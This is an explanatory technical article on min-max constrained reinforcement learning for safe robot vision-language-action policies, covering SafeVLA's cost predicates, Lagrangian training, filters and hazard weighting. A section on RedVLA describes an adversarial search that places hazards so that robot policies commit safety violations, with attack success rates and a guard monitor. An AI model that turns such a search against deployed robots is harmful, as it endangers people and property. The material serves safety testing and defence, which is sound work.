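# Min-max training of robot control policies against identified safety risks

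## Background: robot policies, task reward and safety cost

Min-max training against identified safety risks teaches a robot to do a task without causing harm. Engineers list the kinds of harm they want the robot to avoid and record a cost each time one occurs. Training then adjusts two things against each other: the robot's control policy, which should complete tasks at low cost, and a penalty on safety failures, which rises while failures are too frequent. The best-known case is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Peking University, which applied the method to robots that work from camera images and instructions in ordinary language.

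### Policies and vision-language-action models

A policy is a learned rule that maps a robot's observations and instruction to an action. The robot runs this rule in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, the policy outputs a movement command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors then observe the changed scene. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ gives a probability to each possible action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the observations so far $o_{\le t}$ and the instruction $l$. Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the policy that training changes.

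A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that uses a large neural network to turn images and a language instruction into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts camera images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model from systems already trained on web images and text, so a VLA can often handle objects that never appeared in its robot data.

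The decoder's output varies a good deal between models. The VLA in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes up to four camera images and outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement, and the robot executes perhaps the first 20 before it takes new images. SPOC, the model that SafeVLA starts from, chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as moving the base 20 cm or picking something up. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that controls an entire humanoid. In November 2026, the company released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable VLA.

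From here on, the example is a household robot that someone has told to fetch a cup from the kitchen table. The short way to the table runs close to a stove, where the handle of a hot pan sticks out. The cup stands among several glasses, one of them near the edge of the table. An episode is a single attempt at the errand, which starts with the instruction and ends when the robot has the cup, gives up or runs out of time. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full record of what the robot saw and did during an episode.

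### Imitation first, then reward

Most VLAs learn to control a robot by imitation. Human operators steer robots through thousands of tasks, and training makes the policy more likely to choose what the operators chose. The usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the operator's action and $\mathbb{E}$, the expectation, is an average over the recorded demonstrations. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the operators' actions.

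If the operators all guided their robots carefully around the stove, the policy will tend to go around it too. But the formula contains no term for damage, so it treats a slip of the gripper into empty air the same as an equally unlikely slip into a glass. Careful operators also leave few recordings of a robot that has already drifted up against the pan handle, so the policy has few examples to copy when it most needs them. Xu and colleagues note more generally that the quality and coverage of the demonstrations limit what imitation can achieve, and Li and colleagues add that small errors compound over a long sequence of actions.

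Reinforcement learning is the usual way past that ceiling. The robot now attempts the task itself, and the algorithm makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, a number that measures success at the task. The reward is often very sparse: in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a human supervisor labels the end of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

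$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that early success counts for more than late success. The algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. Episodes differ because objects stand in different places, because instructions differ, and because the policy itself picks actions partly at random. The practice can pay off quickly. On a hard screw-insertion task, a few hours of it took the robot of Xu and colleagues from 20% success to 65%.

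In the cup task, this reward can make the robot less safe. Suppose the way around the stove takes 120 steps and squeezing past the pan takes 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, success is worth about 0.30 after 120 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so training favours squeezing past the pan. Knocking a glass off the table doesn't change the reward, since the cup still arrives. The reward does discourage collisions that stop the robot from finishing, and a policy may learn some caution that way, but only as a by-product. This gap is the starting point for Zhang and colleagues, who say that safety had not been an explicit part of the design of even the most advanced VLAs.

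### Safety cost and the constrained problem

The remedy is to record a second number alongside the reward. A safety cost is a number that the training system logs when the robot breaks a safety rule, usually 1 per violation and 0 otherwise. A true-or-false test, the safety predicate, decides whether a violation has occurred. There can be several types of cost, one for each type of rule, and the cumulative cost of type $i$ is the sum over one episode:

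$$C_i(\tau) = \sum_t c_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$. If the robot brushes the hot pan twice and knocks over one glass, the episode has a cumulative cost of 2 for dangerous equipment and 1 for fragile objects. It may still have a reward of 1.

The cost limit $b_i$ is the highest average cumulative cost of type $i$ that the training problem allows. With it, the problem takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step: it consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds costs and limits. In words, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost stays within every limit. In symbols,

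$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C_i(\tau)\big] \le b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Some statements of the problem, including the one by Li and colleagues, discount costs in the same way as rewards. With or without discounting, reward and cost are tracked separately, so no number of extra cups can make up for exceeding a cost limit.

The constraint limits the expected cumulative cost, regardless of how that cost is spread across episodes. Suppose that out of 100 fetches, 90 cause no violations, 8 cause one each, and 2 cause six each. The average cumulative cost is 0.2. A policy that lightly touches one object in every fifth episode, and never does worse, has the same average. A limit of 0.2 admits both policies, though few people would find them equally acceptable in their own kitchen. In an early version of their paper, Zhang and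 colleagues required every trajectory to have zero cost. They replaced this much stricter requirement with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot solve the strict problem directly.

The limit also doesn't have to be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 20% of the cumulative cost reached on the same task by FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes a robot policy on task reward alone. For finding an object in a house, the limit is about 2.5 units of cost per episode. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define safety as keeping risks within stated limits. A CMDP fits this definition well, but the definition doesn't specify who sets the limits or on what grounds. Zhang and colleagues based their limit on the behaviour of an unsafe baseline, so it is more a target for improvement than a judgement about how much breakage a household should accept.

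### Penalty, constraint or filter

A CMDP is one of three common ways to make a robot behave safely. In the simplest, which needs no constraint, the engineer subtracts a penalty with a fixed weight $w$ from the reward, giving $r - w\,c$, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. The learned behaviour then depends heavily on $w$. The table shows three ways of handling the cup errand, with invented numbers and no discounting.

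| Behaviour | Success | Expected cost | Score, $w = 0.1$ | Score, $w = 1$ | Score, $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the pan | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
| Go around the stove | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the robot squeezes past the pan; with a weight of 1, it goes around; and with a weight of 10, it scores best by staying in its corner. Engineers usually don't know the success rates and costs beforehand, so they have to find a good weight by trial and error, and may have to do so again for the next task. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with alternatives that include a fixed-penalty method with a weight of 1.

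A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. A limit of 0.2 rules out squeezing past the pan, and going around the stove is the better of the two remaining behaviours. Nobody has to decide how many cups a broken glass is worth. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but it is measured in violations per episode, a unit people can discuss. Because the constraint doesn't reward staying below the limit, the solution tends to incur as much cost as the limit allows. A policy that went around the stove three times out of four and squeezed past the pan on the fourth would average exactly 0.2 in cost and succeed 82.5% of the time, and the CMDP would rank it above the policy that always goes around.

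A run-time filter leaves training alone and checks each command just before the motors receive it. In the form that Li and colleagues describe, the filter holds a set $\Omega$ of safe actions and, whenever the policy proposes an action $u$, passes on the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in \Omega} \lVert a - u \rVert^2 .$$

If the policy's command would move the arm into the pan handle, the filter changes the movement just enough to avoid it. Unlike a penalty or constraint in training, the filter can be added to a finished policy and acts on every command.

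Advocates of filters emphasize that advantage. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a safety layer that needs no retraining, objects that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on probabilistic outputs. This is true of the finished policy, since nothing in a CMDP blocks a bad command after training. But the objection fails to distinguish penalties from constraints. A CMDP limits the average cost across episodes but not the cost of any single episode, whereas a fixed penalty limits neither. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects more specifically that methods like SafeVLA, which penalize expected cumulative cost, often leave some violations in place or make the robot overcautious.

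Filters also have drawbacks. They require a mathematical description of the safe set, which is feasible for "keep the arm 5 cm from the pan" but much harder for "do not carry a full cup over the laptop". Li and colleagues also report that a conservative filter blocks valid actions near the boundary of the safe set, and that repeated corrections can push the robot into situations unlike anything in its training data, where the policy performs worse. The approaches can be combined, and a deployed robot will probably need more than one. Parada, for instance, describes a separate reasoning model that detects people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

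### SafeVLA and the min-max description

In a min-max problem, one side tries to make a quantity as small as possible, knowing that the other side will then try to make it as large as possible. For example, when one child cuts a cake and another takes the bigger piece, the first child does best to cut evenly, because this makes the bigger piece as small as possible.

Zhang and colleagues first posted SafeVLA in March 2025, and it appeared that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe their training as working "from a min-max perspective against elicited safety risks". The minimising side is the policy, which training adjusts to lower a combined score of cost and missed reward. The maximising side is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on average cost that rises when that cost exceeds the limit and falls when the limit is met. The multiplier does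 not search for the robot's worst mistakes, so it does not push the glass nearer to the edge of the table or pick out the two disastrous fetches among the hundred.

The hazards come from elsewhere in the method, which is called the integrated safety approach and has four steps. Modelling means specifying the tasks, the scenes and the safety rules, such as not touching an active stovetop or knocking over fragile things next to the target. Eliciting means placing the policy in many varied simulated homes where it breaks these rules, so that the training system can count the violations. Training only in empty rooms would produce no such violations to correct. Constraining means treating the counts as costs in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and using reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to the cost limits. Assuring means testing the trained policy in simulated houses it has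 not seen, and under changed lighting, colours and materials, though these tests do not guarantee safety.

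## Finding the risks and turning them into costs

A penalty on safety failures can only reduce failures that the training system records. The system records an accident only if a test counts it as a violation and a practice scene gives the robot a chance to cause it. Otherwise, the policy receives no penalty for the accident and never learns to avoid it.

### Five hazards and their tests

Zhang and colleagues chose five kinds of hazard and wrote a safety predicate for each. For corners and dangerous equipment, a single step is enough to show a violation. These predicates have the form

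$$\phi(s,a) = 1 \iff P_s(s) \wedge P_a(a) \wedge R(s,a),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". $P_s$ is a condition on the state, $P_a$ is a condition on the action, and $R$ is the relation that makes the two harmful together, such as a movement that ends in a collision.

A corner violation happens when the robot gets stuck or collides in a tight space, for example between the fridge and the wall. The simulator's floor map marks which points the robot can reach. The test counts the reachable points $N$ and unreachable points $M$ within a set distance of the robot. It reports a violation if the robot has collided and $N/M$ is at or below a threshold.

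Dangerous equipment means objects that the robot should never touch, such as a hot stovetop or exposed wiring. The simulator's list of these objects includes gas, handsaws and grenades. A violation occurs when the robot is touching a listed object and the object's state has changed.

Blind spots, fragile collections and critical points involve events at different times, so their predicates apply to a whole trajectory:

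$$\psi(\tau) = 1 \iff \exists\, t_0,\dots,t_k:\; E_0 \wedge \dots \wedge E_k \wedge R_{\text{temporal}}.$$

In words, the events $E_0$ to $E_k$ occur at some steps $t_0$ to $t_k$, and the required link between them, $R_{\text{temporal}}$, holds. The link might be that the robot saw an object before hitting it.

That is the case with a blind spot, where the robot collides with something it saw earlier but no longer sees. The simulator keeps a set $S$ of the objects now in view and a queue $Q$ of the objects in recent observations. When the robot hits an object $x$, the test returns a violation if $x \notin S$ and $x \in Q$. The simulator then updates the queue, whatever the result. Suppose a stool stands near the kitchen table:

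| Step | Movement | In view, $S$ | Seen recently, $Q$ | Collision | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive towards the table | table, stool | empty | none | no |
| 2 | Turn towards the stove | stove | table, stool | none | no |
| 3 | Reverse | stove | table, stool, stove | stool | yes |

The test would have returned no violation if the stool had still been in view at step 3, if the robot had never seen it, or if the robot had seen it so long ago that the stool had dropped out of the queue. The test therefore detects failures of short-term memory. SPOC, the model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, takes in up to 100 past steps, so it has the information it needs to avoid the stool. As written, neither this test nor the corner test covers a robot that drives into a sofa in plain view in the middle of an open room.

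A fragile-collection violation is damage to objects that stand close together, often around the robot's target. The simulator groups movable objects into clusters by position, and a violation occurs when the robot is touching a clustered object that has changed state. The glasses around the cup would probably form a cluster, but so would a pile of wooden spoons, because the grouping doesn't account for fragility.

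A critical point is an object so badly balanced that a slight disturbance can make it fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table. To find these objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push (for example, 0.2 newtons), runs the physics for a fixed number of frames, marks the objects that moved more than a threshold distance, and restores the scene. If a marked object then changes state, the test returns a violation, even if the robot never touched the object but only bumped the table leg and made a glass at the edge fall.

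These tests depend on information that only a simulator has. A real robot cannot push everything in a kitchen and then put it all back, so the finished policy has to recognise hazards from its camera images without the tests. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group despite its name, notes that SafeVLA's cost applies only in the environment its developers built for it.

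### From violations to costs

Each violation adds a cost of 1 at the step where it occurs, so the total cost of a step can exceed 1. If the robot reverses into the unseen stool in a narrow gap, it violates both the corner and the blind-spot predicates, and the step has a cost of 2. A robot that keeps driving into the same wall in a tight space incurs the cost again each time it collides.

When a violation spans several steps, Zhang and colleagues assign the whole cost to the last one. If the robot bumps the table at step 60 and the glass hits the floor at step 63, the cost arrives at step 63, when the robot may already be rolling harmlessly towards the door. Reinforcement learning attributes some of that cost to earlier actions, so the bump becomes less likely, but it also attributes some to the harmless movements after the bump. The episode's cumulative cost is 1 whichever step receives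 it, so the choice of step affects how efficiently the policy learns but not what the cost limit means. Zhang and colleagues say their rule avoids biases from hand-made ways of spreading the cost, and they leave better ways to future work.

*ShieldVLA* instead starts from a single label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. A vision-language model scores every frame for danger, and a simple regression adjusts those scores to fit the episode labels. This gives each frame its own safety value, but the values are noisy. On a navigation task in SafeVLA's environment, a frame from an unsafe episode scored as more dangerous than a frame from a safe episode only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

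Costs of 0 and 1 also don't reflect severity. A plastic cup that falls off the table gets the same cost as a knife. Zhang and colleagues defend this as a clear baseline because severity depends on context. Broken glassware, they argue, matters more in a laboratory than a dropped cup does at home. Graded costs would also work in their framework. But equal weights are also a judgement about severity, and the breakdown of violations in the table shows the effect of that judgement. It gives the average cost per episode for SPOC, which only imitates demonstrations, for the reward-only FLaRe, and for SafeVLA. The last column shows the weights that *ShieldVLA* assigns to the same five hazards.

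| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Weight in *ShieldVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 | 3 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 | 2 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 5 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 4 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 | 5 |
| All five | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 | |

Corners and blind spots account for 96% of FLaRe's cost. Since SafeVLA adds all five types together under one multiplier, a policy could meet the limit of 2.32 by driving more carefully, without becoming any safer around knives or stoves. In practice, violations involving fragile collections and critical points fell sharply, but contact with dangerous equipment was more common under SafeVLA than under FLaRe. The numbers are small, though. Over 200 episodes, they would be 13 violations for SafeVLA and 4 for FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues report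 substantial reductions in every category, which is true relative to SPOC but not to FLaRe.

*ShieldVLA* gives its lowest weights to the two hazards that dominate SafeVLA's total. It also grades each hazard from 0 to 1. For a critical point, an unstable object nearby scores 0.3, one that has shifted slightly scores 0.6, and one that has fallen scores 1. To test whether grading helps, the paper compares its method with a version that uses a plain collision signal instead. On navigation in SafeVLA's environment, grading slightly improved both measures, raising the safe success rate from 0.65 to 0.68 and lowering the cost from 1.60 to 1.44. On the task of fetching an object, grading lowered the cost from 7.14 to 5.50, but the safe success rate fell from 0.60 to 0.49. In two other environments, grading raised the safe success rate but more than doubled the cost. The graded scores were also a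 model's estimates from images, so the experiment changed two things at once. It doesn't settle whether severity weights would help SafeVLA, but it suggests a more detailed cost can introduce new errors.

Physical measurements offer a firmer basis for grading. Fan and colleagues give the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, under which a yes-or-no test treats 201 newtons and 500 newtons alike. Their severity score divides the excess over the limit by a fixed scale and stops at 1:

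$$d = \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\, F - 200)}{400 - 200}\Big),$$

where $F$ is the force in newtons and 400 newtons marks a severe violation. The two contacts then score 0.005 and 1. Fan and colleagues use similar scales for tilt, displacement and joint torque, and score each episode by its worst violation. They caution that equal scores on different scales do not mean equal harm, so someone would still have to decide how many broken glasses are as bad as a fallen knife.

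### The houses where violations happen

Zhang and colleagues named their environment Safety-CHORES. It runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors in which robots can move objects and change their state. ProcTHOR, a system that generates houses automatically, supplied 150,000 of them, and the Objaverse library supplied 800,000 three-dimensional object models. There are three types of task:

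- Safety-ObjNav: find a named object somewhere in a house with several rooms.
- Safety-PickUp: pick up a named object from a surface directly in front of the robot.
- Safety-Fetch: find the object and then pick it up, as in the cup errand.

For each episode, the system selects a house, a random starting position and direction, and a type of object to look for, then generates an instruction. The robot has one camera facing the way it drives and another pointing at its arm. It fails if it doesn't finish within 600 steps. The training and test houses are separate, with ten training houses for every test house.

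Many of the hazards come from the houses themselves, such as narrow gaps between furniture and objects on crowded tables that can fall over. Zhang and colleagues also used their five hazard types to make sure the scenes covered known problems. They ran the same safety tests on several policies in Safety-CHORES and in other household benchmarks, and the cumulative cost was often more than twice as high in Safety-CHORES.

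To test how much these scenes matter, they repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards and left the rest of the method unchanged. On Safety-ObjNav, cumulative cost was 5.01, compared with 1.854 after training in the full environment, and the success rate was 0.645, compared with 0.865. A constraint met in plain rooms evidently did not carry over to furnished houses. This makes sense because the expected cost in a CMDP is an average over the training scenes and does not measure the cost in other scenes.

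However, the experiment removed the hazards and the multi-room houses at the same time. A robot that has only practised in single rooms will probably be worse at searching a house, which could explain much of the lost success and some of the extra collisions. The constraint seems to have reduced the cost even with training in plain rooms, since FLaRe's cost on the same task was 12.356. But a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations had a cost of 4.755, slightly lower than SafeVLA's when trained without the hazards. The training scenes therefore appear to contribute a large part of SafeVLA's advantage over that simpler method.

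Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as actively eliciting unsafe behaviour. What they built is a very wide but fixed distribution of scenes. If $e$ is a scene and $\mu$ is the distribution it comes from, the cost that training limits is

$$J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(\tau) \mid e\big]\Big],$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the cumulative cost of all five types. The policy's behaviour determines which hazards in a house it runs into, but $\mu$ does not depend on $\theta$. If the policy learns to avoid stools and keeps knocking over glasses, the next houses will not have more glasses in them. A failure that needs an unusual arrangement of objects will come up only as often as that arrangement does. The 15 million training steps for Safety-ObjNav amount to at least 25,000 episodes, so an arrangement that occurs once in 10,000 episodes might appear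 only a few times.

### RedVLA: searching for a policy's failures

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a search that does react to the policy. The search adds a hazardous object to an ordinary scene, runs a given policy, and uses the policy's movements to decide where to put the object next. It repeats this until the policy commits the chosen violation, for up to ten rounds. The instruction stays the same, and the search needs no access to the model's internals.

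The objective is to find a starting scene $s_0'$ that makes the cost of one chosen risk as high as possible while the task remains feasible:

$$\max_{s_0'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C_i(\tau) \mid s_0'\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau) \mid s_0'\big] \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the minimum return that counts as success. Here the maximising side changes the world around the robot and the policy stays fixed, whereas in SafeVLA the maximising side changes the weight on cost. In practice, the search doesn't check the policy's success rate in each new scene. It moves a single object and rejects physically impossible positions, on the assumption that a safe way to do the task will remain. That is weaker than the formula, and in one group of scenes none of the policies ever completed the task.

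The researchers tested six VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. They counted an attack as successful when the chosen violation occurred. The success rate, averaged over ten groups of scenes, ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Violations that take a single step, such as grasping a knife, were the easiest to trigger, at more than 95% on average across the models. Those that depend on an earlier event, such as putting a book on a stove that the robot has just turned on, averaged 66.1%.

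More capable policies tended to commit the chosen violation more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 20.6 percentage points more often than OpenVLA in ordinary scenes and committed the violation 25.6 points more often in the altered ones, probably because a weak policy often doesn't get far enough into the task to reach the hazard. Averaged over the six models, the policy both completed the task and committed the violation in half of all attempts, so measuring only the success rate would have missed the problem.

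The search puts the hazard where the policy is likely to hit it, so these rates don't estimate how often robots would fail in normal use. In one comparison, violations occurred in 0.5% of episodes in unaltered scenes and 93.2% with the hazardous object in place. Two of the policies also failed outside simulation, in more than 80% of trials on a real robot arm when a knife was on the target object or cups were in the arm's path.

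In the RedVLA paper, Zhang and colleagues call most safety benchmarks for VLAs passive, including their own Safety-CHORES, because the environments are fixed. Their search varies the position of a hazard, but it still relies on a list of objects and violations that people wrote in advance. They did not include SafeVLA's policy among the six they tested, so its resistance to this kind of search is unknown.

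They used the failures to train a guard for one of the models, $\pi_0$. The guard monitors the policy's internal signals while the robot works and stops the robot when the estimated risk gets too high. On tasks in its training data, the guard reduced the violation rate from 90.9% to 31.4%, while success in ordinary scenes fell by about 4 percentage points. On two tasks it had not seen, violations fell from 98.3% to 46.7% and success fell by 10 points. The researchers did not retrain the policy, so without the guard it would make the same mistakes as before. Other methods train the policy against an adaptive adversary, so that it can learn from the scenes the adversary finds.

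## What is minimised and what is maximised

Training minimises a single quantity, but a task with five kinds of cost, each with its own limit, does not come with one. The min-max form creates one by applying a penalty weight to cost above the limit. SafeVLA takes the maximum over this weight, and that choice determines which failures training must reduce and which it can leave alone.

### From limits to prices

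Write $J_r(\theta)$ for the policy's expected return and $J_{c_i}(\theta)$ for its expected cumulative cost of type $i$. Give each limit $b_i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, the price of one unit of cost above that limit. Flip the sign of the return, so that lower is better, and add the priced excesses:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = -J_r(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \big( J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i \big).$$

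This function is the Lagrangian, and the min-max problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\theta, \lambda).$$

To see that this is still the constrained problem, hold the policy fixed and look at the inner maximum. Each multiplier appears in only one term, so each can be considered alone. If cost $i$ is over its limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger $\lambda_i$ makes $L$ larger without end. If the cost is under its limit, the bracket is negative, any positive $\lambda_i$ lowers $L$, and the maximum is at $\lambda_i = 0$. If the cost is exactly at the limit, the term is zero whatever the multiplier. So

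$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\theta, \lambda) = \begin{cases} -J_r(\theta) & \text{if } J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \text{ for every } i, \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because any policy over a limit has an infinite value, the outer minimisation rejects it, however high its return, and picks the policy with the best return among the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as putting safety first and task performance second. That description is exact as long as "safety" means keeping average cost within the limit.

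The table applies this to the cup errand, with the same invented success rates and costs as before and a limit of 0.2. The middle columns give $L$ for four values of the multiplier.

| Behaviour | Success | Cost | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ | Maximum over $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the pan | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.900 | −0.825 | −0.600 | 2.100 | ∞ |
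| Go around the stove | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.800 | −0.825 | −0.900 | −1.800 | −0.800 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.200 | −2.000 | 0 |

Going around the stove has the lowest value in the last column, so it is the best of the three behaviours. Within any single middle column, the comparison is the same as with a fixed penalty. The term $\lambda_i b_i$ doesn't depend on the policy, so at a given multiplier the limit shifts all three values by the same amount without changing their order. The limit affects the policy only through the multiplier.

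### The limits missing from SafeVLA's equation

The min-max equation that Zhang and colleagues print has no limits in it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[ -J_r(\theta) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, J_{c_i}(\theta) \Big].$$

Taken literally, this problem is much stricter. Costs are never negative, so the inner maximum would be infinite for any policy that ever commits a violation, and so only a policy with zero average cost would qualify.

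The limit is probably missing from SafeVLA's min-max equation because the notation changed. SafeVLA's training follows *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method for training chat models using separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The min-max equation in *Safe RLHF* doesn't show the limit either, because the paper's definition of expected cost already includes it. The first version of SafeVLA did the same, but the current version defines the cost without the limit and keeps the old equation. Its appendix does include the limit in the multiplier's update, which is proportional to $J_C(\theta) - b$. Since the limit affects only the multiplier, the error in the printed equation doesn't change how the policy trains.

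### Weights, risk types and scenarios

How much protection min-max training gives against the worst case depends on what the maximum ranges over, and research on safe robots uses at least three different choices.

In the Lagrangian the maximum ranges over penalty weights. They have no upper bound, and their effect is to enforce limits on averages.

The maximum can instead range over risk types. The policy then minimises whichever average cost is highest:

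$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{i}\; J_{c_i}(\theta).$$

This also has a form with weights, which makes it easy to confuse with the Lagrangian. Suppose the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and must sum to 1. The weighted sum $\sum_i w_i J_{c_i}$ is then an average of the costs, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Putting all the weight on the largest cost reaches that value, so

$$\max_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1}\; \sum_i w_i\, J_{c_i}(\theta) = \max_i J_{c_i}(\theta).$$

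*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies weights of this kind to rewards, aiming to raise the lowest one. It proves that the best achievable weighted score is a convex function of the weights, which makes the worst weights tractable to find. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) considers this worst-case rule alongside the plain weighted sum and a softened minimum. The softened minimum should in theory give less conservative policies than the worst-case rule.

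Finally, the maximum can range over scenarios. With $e$ for a scene and $C(\tau)$ for the total cost of an episode, the policy minimises its cost in the worst scene:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{e}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ C(\tau) \mid e \big].$$

Adversarial training, covered later, takes a maximum of this kind, whereas SafeVLA averages over its simulated houses. A maximum over reweightings of the episodes gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes.

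The difference between limiting a total and limiting the worst type shows up in a small example. Two policies fetch the cup equally often, and their average costs per errand are:

| | Corners | Glasses | Stove | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A limit of 2.2 on the sum admits A and rejects B. An objective that minimises the worst type selects B. B is not obviously the better robot, since it touches the hot stove 0.8 times per errand and A never does. Both rules weight a stove contact and a bumped corner equally and differ only in how they combine the counts. An owner who cares most about the stove would want a separate, low limit on stove contact, which neither rule includes.

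The Lagrangian with one multiplier per type does provide separate limits, and during training it also has some of the character of a worst-type objective. Suppose the engineer caps the sum of the multipliers at $\Lambda$. The inner maximum then becomes

$$-J_r(\theta) + \Lambda \cdot \max\!\Big( 0,\; \max_i \big( J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i \big) \Big),$$

because all the available weight goes to the limit that the policy exceeds by most. As $\Lambda$ grows, this approaches the hard constraint. With only one multiplier for everything, there is no weight to move from one hazard to another.

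### One multiplier for five hazards

SafeVLA's main text gives each hazard its own multiplier and its own limit. The training that Zhang and colleagues set out in their appendix is simpler. At each step it adds up the costs of all types, $c_t = \sum_k c_k(s_t, a_t)$, and it applies a single multiplier and a single limit to the total. The problem it addresses is therefore

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{5} J_{c_k}(\theta) \le b.$$

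This limits the average total, as in the choice of policy A above. It also weights all hazards equally, so a bumped corner counts as much as a touched stove. If avoiding a bump loses less return than avoiding a stove touch, the best strategy is to reduce bumps first, and there is no incentive to reduce stove touches until avoiding another bump would lose as much return.

The earlier breakdown by hazard fits that account. Training had to remove about 10.96 violations per episode to bring SPOC's total down to the limit, and the reductions for corners and blind spots alone add up to 10.88, or 99% of that. SafeVLA exceeded FLaRe in contact with dangerous equipment by 0.045 per episode, about 2% of the pooled limit, which is too little to affect whether SafeVLA met it.

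Setting a separate limit for each hazard would have led to a different conclusion. The next table does this using Zhang and colleagues' rule, which sets the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost.

| Hazard | 20% of FLaRe's cost | SafeVLA's cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.558 | 0.535 | yes |
| Blind spot | 0.746 | 1.090 | no |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.004 | 0.065 | no |
| Fragile collection | 0.050 | 0.025 | yes |
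| Critical point | 0.044 | 0.055 | no |

SafeVLA's total of 1.770 is well below the pooled limit, but three of the five hazards would exceed their limits if each had its own. The excess for critical points could easily be chance, since there were 11 violations over 200 episodes and the limit would allow about 9. Repeated bumps against the same stove in one episode could account for much of the equipment figure. The evidence of an excess is stronger for blind spots, which had 218 violations where the limit would allow about 149.

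Minimising the cost of the worst hazard type would not have solved the equipment problem. Blind spots have the highest of SafeVLA's five costs, so training would focus on reducing that cost and neglect equipment, whose cost is about one seventeenth as large. Protecting against a rare and serious hazard requires either a limit whose strictness is proportional to the hazard's severity or a severity weight.

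There are still practical reasons for pooling. An equipment limit of 0.004 allows one violation in 250 episodes. Most batches of training experience would contain no violations, and the multiplier for that hazard would gradually fall between accidents. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many methods train with only one constraint and that using several at once can make training unstable. It identifies two difficult cases, redundant constraints and conflicting ones. Constraints can easily conflict in a kitchen. For instance, if the way around the stove leads through a narrow gap by the fridge, lowering the equipment cost raises the corner cost.

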